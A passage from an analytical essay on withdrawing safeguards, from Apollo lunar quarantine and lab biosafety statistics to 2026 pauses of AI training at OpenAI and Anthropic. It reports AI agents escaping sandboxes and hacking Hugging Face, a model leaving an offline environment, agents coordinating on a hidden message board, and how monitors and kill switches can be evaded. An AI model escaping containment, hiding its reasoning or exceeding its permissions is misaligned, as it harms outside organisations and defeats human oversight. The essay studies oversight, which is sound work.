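NASA had twice kept the quarantine because the next samples might be different, but it did not apply that reasoning consistently afterwards. Apollo 16 landed deep in the highlands and Apollo 17 brought back the programme's deepest core, from nearly three metres down, both without quarantine. NASA had a reasonable defence, because what it had learned about the Moon also applied to the new sites. The surface had probably been as hostile to life for billions of years as the astronauts found it. That argument explained why nothing could live there, so it did not depend on how many samples had tested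 clean.

### What a clean result shows when the containment leaked

No outbreak followed the Moon landings, but this is weak evidence that the quarantine worked, because we would expect the same result even if it had failed every time. Degroot concludes that the protocol looked like a success "only because it was not needed". Suppose the chance that the dust carried a microbe able to cause an outbreak was one in a million. The chance of seeing no outbreak was then 100 per cent with a perfect quarantine and 99.9999 per cent with one that always leaked.

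The leaks provided a little evidence about whether the dust was harmful. People breathed it, and the capsule was opened in the Pacific, without any known harm. If the containment had been perfect, nobody outside would have been exposed, and all the evidence would have had to come from the tests inside.

The same problem affects any safeguard with a good record. Suppose a laboratory runs 300 experiments inside sealed cabinets and nobody falls ill. If the cabinets leaked in three of them, staff were exposed to the organism only three times. The full record is a reason to think the work is safe with the cabinets, but a manager who wants to remove them can rely only on those three exposures.

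### The 3/n rule

A simple calculation shows how little three harmless exposures can establish. Let p be the chance of harm in one trial. The chance of getting through one trial safely is 1 − p, so if the trials are independent, the chance of getting through n of them is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

A high value of p makes a long clean record unlikely. To find the upper bound at 95 per cent confidence, statisticians look for the value of p at which a clean record would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

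(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and:

p ≈ 3/n

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend this rule to surgeons who report no deaths in a series of operations. They limit it to series of more than 30 patients, because the last approximation fails when n is small.

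| Clean trials | 3/n | Exact upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 63% |
| 300 | 1% | 0.99% |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million |

Three clean trials, as many as Apollo 11, 12 and 14 provided, are still compatible with a chance of harm as high as 63 per cent per trial. Even 300 clean trials are compatible with harm in one trial in every hundred. These figures are upper bounds, not estimates, so the true rate may be far lower, but a clean record alone doesn't show that it is.

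The rule holds only if the events are independent and have a constant probability, as O'Reilly's *Case Summary* states. Taylor and colleagues examined 48 lunar samples. If each were an independent trial, the upper bound would be about 6 per cent. But the samples came from six landing sites, and those from one site may all be sterile for the same local reason. Counting each site as one trial raises the bound to 39 per cent. Similarly, injecting 300 mice with dust from one bag tests only one bag of dust.

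A record of trials without harm is also weaker evidence if monitoring could have missed some cases. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm and how long it followed its patients. If monitoring would catch only half of all cases, the upper bound on the rate of harm doubles from 3/n to 6/n, and 300 trials with no detected harm rule out only rates above about 2 per cent.

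Planners can't learn much about rare disasters by repeating the experiment and waiting. They need tests that make the harm more likely to appear, such as the polyoma team's injections of mice, or an explanation of why the harm can't happen, such as the Moon's hostile surface.

### A schedule for withdrawing the measures

Suppose a laboratory begins to study an unfamiliar microbe from deep underground. It keeps the work in sealed cabinets, isolates the staff after each series of experiments, heats all waste to kill the microbe and regularly tests the staff and the drains. Its schedule might look like this:

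| Step | Measure to withdraw | Evidence required first | What brings it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Isolation of staff | The microbe does not infect human cells or 300 injected mice, using samples from several sites. | An unexplained illness among the staff |
| 2 | Sealed cabinets | In trials, the microbe dies quickly on skin and benches, and a year of tests after step 1 finds no infection. | The live microbe on anyone's skin or clothing |
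| 3 | Heating of waste | The microbe fails to survive in soil and sewage inside a closed test plant. | The live microbe downstream of the laboratory |
| 4 | Testing of staff and drains | Several years pass without a detection, and staff show that the tests can find harmless microbes planted as a check. | A new strain, or samples from a different kind of site |

The planners should fill in the evidence column before the results arrive. Otherwise a team that is tired of the cabinets can decide that whatever it has just found is enough. They can still change a requirement if they learn something unexpected, but they should have to explain why.

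The laboratory removes one measure at a time so that the others can limit the damage if it has made a mistake, and so that it knows which change to reverse. If it gave up the cabinets and the isolation together and someone fell ill, the infection could spread before anyone noticed. Each step also needs time to show its effects, so a week between steps is too short if the illness takes a month to appear.

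The laboratory drops monitoring last because it needs monitoring to find out whether the earlier steps were safe. Monitoring also costs less than isolating people and interferes less with the work. But it can't undo an escape, so staged withdrawal is unsuitable for mirror bacteria, where a single escape might cause irreversible harm.

The laboratory should keep each measure it withdraws on standby for at least one more step. If it sells the cabinets the day after step 2, it will have none to bring back if the trigger for restoring them is met. Someone on site also needs the authority to restore a measure immediately, without first proving that the microbe is to blame.

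A trigger this sensitive will cause false alarms. When NASA's scientists examined a camera that Apollo 12 had brought back from an old lunar probe, they found *Streptococcus mitis*, a harmless bacterium from the human throat. They concluded that a technician had breathed on the camera before its launch, but the laboratory was so leaky that the bacteria may have come from the scientists themselves. If contamination produces a false positive in 1 per cent of samples, a batch of 48 has a 38 per cent chance of containing at least one. The laboratory can restore the last measure it withdrew as soon as a positive result appears, then repeat the test with fresh samples. It can withdraw the measure again only if the repeats are clean and the staff can trace the contamination.

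## Pausing and resuming a large AI training run

Biology laboratory staff who get a worrying test result can restore a safeguard and keep working. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic went further and stopped parts of their advanced AI training. They strengthened their safeguards and then had to decide what evidence would justify starting again.

### What containment, monitoring and shutdown mean in an RL run

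In an RL run, a model might have to repair a faulty program. It writes commands, a computer runs them, and another program scores the result. The step in which the model produces its output is called inference. Because the commands really run, a model with internet access could damage other people's computers during training.

Containment in such a run is mainly a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited network access where the model's commands run. Monitoring tracks what the model does and alerts people to trouble, but does not confine the model. Shutdown stops the model from producing more output. Developers also rely on alignment, which means making the model behave as intended and respond to human oversight. An aligned model would not try to leave the sandbox, so the sandbox is the backup containment in case alignment fails.

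An unreleased model can be more dangerous than a finished one. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) points out that models in development may not have completed their safety and alignment training. Developers also test dangerous abilities with some safeguards switched off, as OpenAI did in July. RL itself can teach bad habits, because a model may find a way to earn a high score without doing what its developers wanted.

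OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, requires OpenAI to reduce the risks of a model sufficiently before releasing it if the model reaches the level the policy calls High. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risks during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

OpenAI had an early warning from a model designed to work alone for very long periods. Older models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying, according to the company's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). Staff saw it take unauthorised actions that existing tests had not predicted, so they suspended internal access. They turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions, and added a monitor that examines whole sequences of actions,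 because each step can look acceptable by itself.

OpenAI replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved to decide whether to restore access. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company rated the ones they missed as low severity. The replay was useful evidence about known failures, but it could not show how the safeguards would handle a new one. OpenAI restored only limited access and kept monitoring the model.

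### The Hugging Face incident

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the agents also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name. METR investigated the attack and reported on 26 August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part.

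OpenAI ran the agents without their usual guardrails because it expected the sandbox to contain them, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Its monitoring focused on internal use of its most advanced models and on its main RL runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and did not cover every run in which a model used tools.

OpenAI responded with a series of pauses, none of which stopped all its work. The entries in the table come mainly from OpenAI's own statements and from Forlini.

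| Pause | What stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| After the July incident | Inference with the most advanced models in research clusters, for jobs that could run code or use tools to reach the internet | A more restricted way of running code returned fairly quickly. Other jobs resumed one at a time. |
| From 7 August | Internal work on Astra, an unreleased model, that did not meet stricter security rules | Astra training and tests that met the rules |
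| Two weeks, announced on 18 August | RL training on the latest models intended for release | Smaller-scale training and tests, other research, and work on products for customers |
| Until 28 August | The largest planned RL run | Smaller-scale training and tests |
| 20 September to 1 October | Training, evaluation and tool use with the most capable models | Work on less capable models, and security tests that used OpenAI's best hacking models |

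### Astra and the August pauses

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber capability. A model can meet OpenAI's definition of that level by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended systems from only a general goal. Astra had taken no part in the Hugging Face attack, so the company had a second reason for concern.

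OpenAI had not established that Astra was this capable, but it required the stricter safeguards because Astra might be. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow development until the safeguards were in place. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work into the more secure environments first, and a significant number of other jobs were still waiting on 18 August.

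That day OpenAI also disclosed the two-week RL pause, during which it had strengthened its research environments, attacked them to find weaknesses, and extended its monitoring. Forlini said this was the first time the company had paused any part of AI development over safety. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident, although the incident had made them more urgent.

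OpenAI kept its largest run on hold for longer because it wanted to use smaller runs to study the model's behaviour, check the safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. It did not publish a standard that this evidence had to meet. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) described the run as still on hold on 26 August. OpenAI started it two days later, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

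Smaller runs are a sensible first stage because they cost less to stop and give a model fewer chances to do harm. But smaller runs would not reveal an ability that appears only after more training. Similarly, the engineers who tested emergency cooling on a nine-inch reactor core could not be sure that a full-sized core would behave the same way.

### The September pause and the restart

An unplanned event then tested OpenAI's containment. By September, the company was training its most advanced models in what it calls an "offline world", where they have no live internet access and practise browsing on saved copies of web pages. On 20 September, a research model in training got out of it and gained limited access to the real internet, which it used to reach another company's chatbot.

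The new monitoring worked better than the containment. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI paused its most advanced training for 11 days.

During the pause, teams of agents searched the research environments for weaknesses. For this, OpenAI had to run some of its most dangerous models, even though it had stopped most other work with them. The exception made sense because the company needed a skilled attacker to test whether the repaired containment would hold one. Running these models meant that the tests also needed strong containment.

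The agents found previously unknown flaws in outside services that OpenAI had kept connected for purposes such as logging. Business Standard quotes OpenAI's admission that the agents found vulnerabilities "in almost every one of these services". The company says it fixed the flaws and tightened its network restrictions. It resumed training on 1 October, still without live internet access, and disclosed the restart on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

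The main evidence for restarting was the agents' failure to find a route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from the monitors, which OpenAI reported in a statement quoted by ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). There could still be a route that is hard to use or that the monitors would notice. The result also depends on how good the attackers were. A later model might find a route that these agents missed, so OpenAI has set aside computing power to repeat the attacks continuously.

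OpenAI could have gone further by physically separating its data centres from the internet. Lowyat.NET's *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, doubted this would be worthwhile, because research teams would have to work at data centres around the world. OpenAI's offline world is less disruptive, and the company says that training and most evaluation do not need the live internet.

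OpenAI plans to keep the restriction until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company did not explain what those safeguards would look like. If OpenAI decides what is good enough only after seeing the results, it may struggle to resist commercial pressure to accept whatever it has. The microbe laboratory avoided this problem by filling in its evidence column first.

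### Who could check the evidence

Most of the formal checks on these decisions were inside OpenAI. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. In August OpenAI was already rewriting the framework and said it intended to involve outside organisations, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

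The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in 2026. It also reports that OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the fixes.

OpenAI expanded outside access on 16 November by signing agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest RL run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The agreements came more than six weeks after the October restart, so the assessments can inform only later decisions.

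In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's promise to give evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI may ask Apollo, one of the assessors, to remove confidential material from its reports, but it can't request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions.

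A check on these terms could still be valuable, because readers would at least know where the evidence was missing, which they usually can't learn from a company's own announcement.

### Half an hour to raise the alarm and half an hour to clear it

Under OpenAI's August rules, the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system first detects worrying activity. If the system identifies a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who then have another 30 minutes to prove that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

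An uncertain result therefore counts in favour of stopping, which can make sense even when most alarms are false. Suppose the monitors check a million sessions, one of which involves a real breach. They have a 95 per cent chance of catching it, but they also raise a false alarm in one session out of 10,000. There will be about 100 false alarms, so any particular alert has just under a 1 per cent chance of being real.

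Now suppose a pause costs $100,000 and prevents $50 million of damage if the breach is real. Pausing breaks even when the chance of a real breach is one in 500, so it is worthwhile here even if the teams learn nothing in their half hour. If false alarms were ten times as common, the chance that an alert was real would fall to about one in 1,000. Pausing for every alert would then cost more than it saved, unless the teams could dismiss most of the false ones.

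Monitoring also uses compute throughout the run, which OpenAI estimates at roughly 20 per cent of the inference compute it covers. The run's total compute rises by less than 20 per cent, because developers also need compute to adjust the model after each round of attempts. If inference accounted for half the run's compute, monitoring would add 10 per cent to the total. OpenAI requires monitoring for all RL training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as its Sol model use tools. On 7 August, it extended the requirement for Astra to all inference with tools.

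OpenAI tested the system by replaying the recorded activity from July. According to Business Today, the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. A pause half an hour after the alert would have come more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI built this system after the attack, so it knew what the system needed to catch. The September alert is better evidence because the company did not know that breach was coming.

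An hour may also be too long to stop a faster attack. OpenAI's long-running model once took about an hour to get past a restriction and post its work on a public website. The company's September guidelines for safety cases therefore suggest that a system should be able to pause a run automatically, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

On 9 November OpenAI announced Control Room, a system for carrying out a decision to stop research jobs. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that each job receives an identification number. Whenever a job requests output from a model, the inference system checks with Control Room that the job still has permission. Within 35 seconds of a stop order, the model can no longer produce output for that job. If Control Room fails, the inference system refuses every request.

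The engineers put this control in the inference system because researchers constantly change the code for their own jobs, and an update could break a shutdown that relied on that code. Control Room can block a model even if the job doesn't respond to the stop command.

Its 35-second limit starts only after a person or a monitoring system decides to intervene. If the earlier steps take the full hour, eliminating the 35 seconds would shorten the response by about 1 per cent. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* adds that the research process may continue after the model loses permission to produce output. A program an agent had already started might therefore keep running, so a sandbox is still needed.

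CIOL also notes that OpenAI has published no independent performance results for Control Room and no figures for how often false alarms led to interventions. Without a false-alarm rate, outsiders can't repeat the break-even calculation with real numbers.

### Why OpenAI's November policy does not rely on the sandbox alone

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes a different mix of safeguards for each stage of a model's life. During research, the company mainly contains models in sandboxes and monitors them. When employees start to use a model, it may need access to the wider internet, company messages and source code, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 explains in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The sandbox then offers less protection, so OpenAI relies more on alignment, monitoring and controls that block harmful actions.

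The company does not yet have enough evidence of alignment to rely on it during research. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) accepts that nobody can test a model in every situation it might meet. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. In one study, models that often reasoned about the purpose of a test respected warnings more often in real use than in similar tests, so the tests made them look worse behaved than they were. OpenAI warns that tests can also make a model look better behaved than it is.

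A sandbox is useful here because it should limit what a model can do regardless of the model's intentions, as long as the model can't find a weakness in it. OpenAI concluded from the July incident that it could not count on this with highly capable models. The September breach and the flaws that OpenAI's own agents discovered supported that conclusion.

Monitoring helps most if it fails independently of the sandbox. Suppose a model escapes the sandbox in one run out of 100, and monitoring fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, a model escapes unnoticed in one run out of 1,000. But a model clever enough to escape may also be better at hiding. If monitoring missed half of all escapes for that reason, a model would escape unnoticed in one run out of 200.

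OpenAI's monitors partly address this by using several kinds of evidence. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity, and other AI systems then examine its actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. Forlini points to research showing that a model's written reasoning does not always reveal its real motives. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters that the company had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions in their written reasoning.

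OpenAI trains against AI models, uses them to attack its sandboxes and investigate alerts, and expects them to do most of its security work soon. If those models share a blind spot, the attackers and the monitors could still miss the same flaw. Outside assessors who use their own methods could help find it.

### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic also stopped some of its work after Claude models breached three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations. It disclosed the breaches on 30 July. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, posted on 31 August, it reported that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. An RL environment is a set of tasks, tools and scoring rules in which a model trains.

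This pause was more selective than OpenAI's two-week stop because Anthropic paused only the environments that seemed most dangerous. A selective pause lets useful work continue, but it depends on the developer's ability to tell which work is dangerous. OpenAI had misjudged that when it decided which runs to monitor before July.

In November, Anthropic postponed pretraining its next flagship model until January, a delay of at least six weeks. During pretraining, a model acquires its basic abilities by learning from a huge collection of data. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted stronger safeguards and better alignment than it had at the time, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no safety incident had caused the delay.

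Pretraining normally poses less danger of an immediate escape than an RL run with tools, because the model is learning to predict data, not carrying out commands. The delay therefore gave Anthropic more time before the model became capable enough to need the new safeguards. Anthropic moved dozens of engineers to safety, security and related work, began transferring more than 100 other employees, and started training sensitive models on isolated computers. Smaller research projects continued.

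Anthropic said it would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. That is better than a fixed restart date, but the company will judge its own progress. It also reported fixing more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. That is a great deal of work, but outsiders can infer little about the remaining risk unless they know how serious the flaws were and how many are left.

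### Evidence of a working system, or of safeguards that came too late

Defenders of OpenAI can point first to Astra as evidence that the company did not ignore its safeguards. OpenAI's own tests raised the concern before release, its policy called for safeguards during development, and it slowed the work at considerable cost. In September, monitoring caught a breach within minutes, and OpenAI stopped far more than the affected run. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that OpenAI also postponed a version of Astra, GPT-6.1, to allow more time to meet its safety requirements.

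Critics can answer that OpenAI closed basic gaps only after its agents had attacked someone. OpenAI staff said at a security conference that the agents had been working together for months before the July attack, using a message board that employees did not know about. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, told Fortune that closely watching agents' records was "101 of agent monitoring".

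California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges in a lawsuit filed in November that the July attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, and that OpenAI put growth and rapid development before safety. No court has yet ruled on these claims. OpenAI began a broad review after the attack and has since informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

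The July pause supports the critics, since the better monitoring came after the attack. The Astra decision supports the defenders, although the attack had already put OpenAI under more pressure to be careful. The events of September support both sides, because the monitoring and the pause worked but were needed only because the containment had failed, 23 days after OpenAI had been confident enough to start its largest run.

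That failure is the best reason to doubt the evidence behind the August restart. OpenAI had listed the kinds of evidence it wanted but had not said publicly how much would be enough. Before its next restart, it could announce a specific test, such as a set number of hours in which its best attacking models fail to reach the internet. It could also ask METR to confirm the result and inspect the repairs. If the model still escaped, OpenAI and its critics would know which test had given false reassurance.

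## When stopping alone may not prevent the outcome

A company can pause only its own training run. Some AI developers therefore argue that a promise to stop achieves nothing if rivals would create the same danger anyway. This argument can be right, but the existence of careless rivals is not enough to make it right.

### The benefit of stopping is a difference

A company deciding whether to stop has to compare two probabilities:

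benefit of stopping = P(disaster if we continue) − P(disaster if we stop)

Suppose five companies are developing a dangerous kind of AI. Each has a 2.1 per cent chance of causing a worldwide disaster, independently of the others. The chance that at least one causes a disaster is 1 − 0.979⁵, or about 10 per cent. If one company stops and the other four carry on as before, the chance falls to 1 − 0.979⁴, or about 8 per cent.

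Stopping would reduce the risk of disaster by two percentage points, even though an 8 per cent risk would remain. If the disaster would kill a million people, that reduction would prevent 20,000 expected deaths. The company still has to weigh this benefit against the drawbacks of stopping.

The benefit of stopping is zero only if the company adds no risk of its own, if disaster is certain without it, or if its absence increases the risk from its rivals by as much as its own work would have added. If the rivals' risk rises by more than that, stopping makes disaster more likely. A near-certain disaster doesn't reduce the benefit to zero. If the other four companies had a 90 per cent chance of causing a disaster between them, the fifth would still add about 0.2 percentage points.

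| What the other four do when one company stops | Risk if it stops | Benefit of stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down too | 5% | +5 points |
| Carry on as before | 8% | +2 points |
| Take more risks | 10% | 0 |
| Take many more risks | 12% | −2 points |

The argument that stopping alone may not prevent the outcome applies only to a disaster that several companies could cause. OpenAI could have prevented its agents' attack on Hugging Face by stopping their run, whatever its rivals were doing. Having rivals is therefore no reason for a company to give up its means of stopping a run that is going wrong.

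The remaining 8 per cent is a reason to add further measures while keeping this one. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) describes OpenAI's idea of a "defenders window", a limited period when defenders can use advanced AI to strengthen critical systems before powerful hacking abilities spread. A company that has paused its largest run can still help them do this.

### How Anthropic changed its pause commitment

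Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, matched levels of AI ability with the safeguards they needed. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic as saying that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind. Anthropic kept the commitment when it revised the policy in October 2024.

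Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped the commitment. The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow those recommendations if its rivals don't.

An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) contains narrower promises, mainly about "highly capable" models. A model reaches that level if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research has dramatically sped up AI progress.

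| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have such a model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument | To delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs |
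| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The main change is in the first row, where the promise to delay lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The appendix does not specify how many months make a lead significant. It also contains no promise to delay in a close race against a careless rival, which may be the most dangerous situation. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in cases the promises don't cover.

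### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' answer

Anthropic argues that one developer pausing alone could make the industry more dangerous. If others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The company accepted that this had not happened yet but thought it likely. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that it also cited heightened competition and a lack of effective regulation. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

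*Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) gives the most detailed defence. Karnofsky led the policy's rewrite at Anthropic but gives his own views. He expected the old policy to require protection against theft by hostile states, possibly within two years. He saw no plausible way to achieve that without pausing development, potentially for years.

He also doubts that a lone pause would alarm anyone. In May 2025 Anthropic added safeguards because it could no longer show that the risk of its models helping people make certain weapons was low. More than nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He expects this "grey zone" to last a long time, and thinks a company that paused within it would look deluded and help its rivals raise money and recruit.

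Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to slow down or stop if it found that a model had crossed certain thresholds. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable judgements. He expects it to describe the risks more candidly now that there is no automatic penalty.

Critics answer that this leaves the decision to the company's judgement. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that Anthropic has given up hard commitments and will rely on arguments it finds reasonable. He adds that the company had already changed some requirements when they became inconvenient. Karnofsky replies that the policy always allowed for revision if other developers did not make similar commitments, although he admits that Anthropic let people believe it had bound itself.

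Karnofsky is probably right that a company will be tempted to misjudge a test if failing it means stopping. Removing that consequence is one solution, but Anthropic could also have given the judgement to someone else. The panel that reviewed American nuclear tests had to ignore cost and schedules, so its members were freer to express doubt. Anthropic has partly done this by requiring outside review of its risk reports for highly capable models. The reviewers can publish their disagreements, but they don't decide whether training continues.

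### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind allow themselves

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, the company may lower the safeguards it requires of itself if another developer releases a system with dangerous abilities and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

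The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework was less specific. The company treated some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would do little good unless all the relevant developers adopted them. It said its own adoption of them might depend on what others did.

OpenAI's clause is the closest to the formula because it requires the company to ask whether relaxing its safeguards would change the total risk. Google DeepMind's text includes no such test. Both texts may be out of date. Google DeepMind has since revised its framework, and OpenAI was rewriting its own in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. The following month Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote that the framework required the company to slow or stop work on systems it could not sufficiently safeguard.

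### Would rivals carry on?

Karnofsky did not believe any leading AI company would pause significantly on its own because of a policy like Anthropic's. Within months OpenAI had paused some of its most advanced training, and Anthropic later postponed a large training run. These pauses lasted days or weeks, much shorter than the years he had in mind, but they show that a company can stop before its rivals agree to.

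It is less clear that one company's pause leads others to stop. Just days before OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic had said that its own safeguards made one unnecessary. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Anthropic's proposals, points out that Google released four advanced Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

A company can reduce the average risk by stopping even if it isn't confident that others will follow. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the other four companies in the example also stop, which would reduce the risk to zero. Otherwise they take more risks, and the chance of disaster is 10 per cent, the same as if nobody had stopped. Stopping then lowers the average risk from 10 to 7 per cent, a benefit of three percentage points, even though it will most likely achieve nothing.

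### Is a lost lead lost for good?

Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei called Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He said they usually lead Chinese models by no more than six to 12 months. By those figures, a company three months ahead could pause for six weeks and keep about half its lead.

Anthropic's shares rose about 9 per cent on the day it announced the delay, according to a CNBC report cited in Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*. This suggests that investors did not see the delay as ruinous, but it is weak evidence because it covers only one day and Amodei made several proposals at the same time.

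A pause of several years would be different. A short one might be too if AI systems begin to design their successors, because a small lead could then grow quickly. But that would also make continuing more dangerous, so it isn't necessarily a reason not to stop.

### Can a company judge its own safety?

A developer that says "better us than them" needs to know how dangerous both sides are. Suppose a company believes that its work adds one point of risk and that stopping would make its rivals' work two points riskier. By its own estimate, stopping would raise the total risk by one point. But if its work actually adds four points, stopping would lower the total risk by two.

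Karnofsky admits that Anthropic finds it very hard to know what safeguards its competitors have, or even how capable their unreleased models are. OpenAI likewise complains in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, that it increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. Each company also has a commercial reason to believe that it is more careful than its competitors.

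### What if every company reasons the same way?

In the example, each company's withdrawal would remove only about two of the ten percentage points of risk. If all five continue because they think this is too little to matter, the risk stays at 10 per cent, whereas it would fall to zero if they all stopped.

A company that continues can also push its rivals to go faster. Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, encourages others to race as well. The company may therefore be responsible for part of the 10 per cent, in addition to the risk from its own models.

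This resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by acting selfishly whatever the others do, but all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. An agreement that binds everyone can solve such a problem. Karnofsky rejects the comparison because he thinks some companies close behind the leaders would see another company's pause as an opportunity, not a warning. If he is right, a remedy will work only if it also binds companies that don't want to pause.

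### Proposals for shared stopping conditions

The leading AI companies began to talk about "pacing" in summer 2026, when they signed a joint letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member quoted by Axios, explained that pacing means laboratories take enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, by choice or because they have to, rather than delay for a fixed period.

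In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower improvement in AI abilities so that safety work could catch up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan:

1. Outside evaluators work inside each company, with access similar to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
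3. Democratic governments seek a wider agreement, including with authoritarian ones.

The evaluators would help companies judge their rivals, and a company is more likely to stop if it can check that others have stopped too. The second step faces a legal obstacle, because competitors who agree to hold back their products may break competition law. Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination would need government support. Mowshowitz suggested in September that Anthropic hold back its next top models while OpenAI was being cautious, without announcing any commitment.

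On 30 November Amodei asked Congress for binding rules. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that his proposals would let authorities block training or use of a model if its abilities passed certain limits without matching improvements in safeguards. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait of its own.

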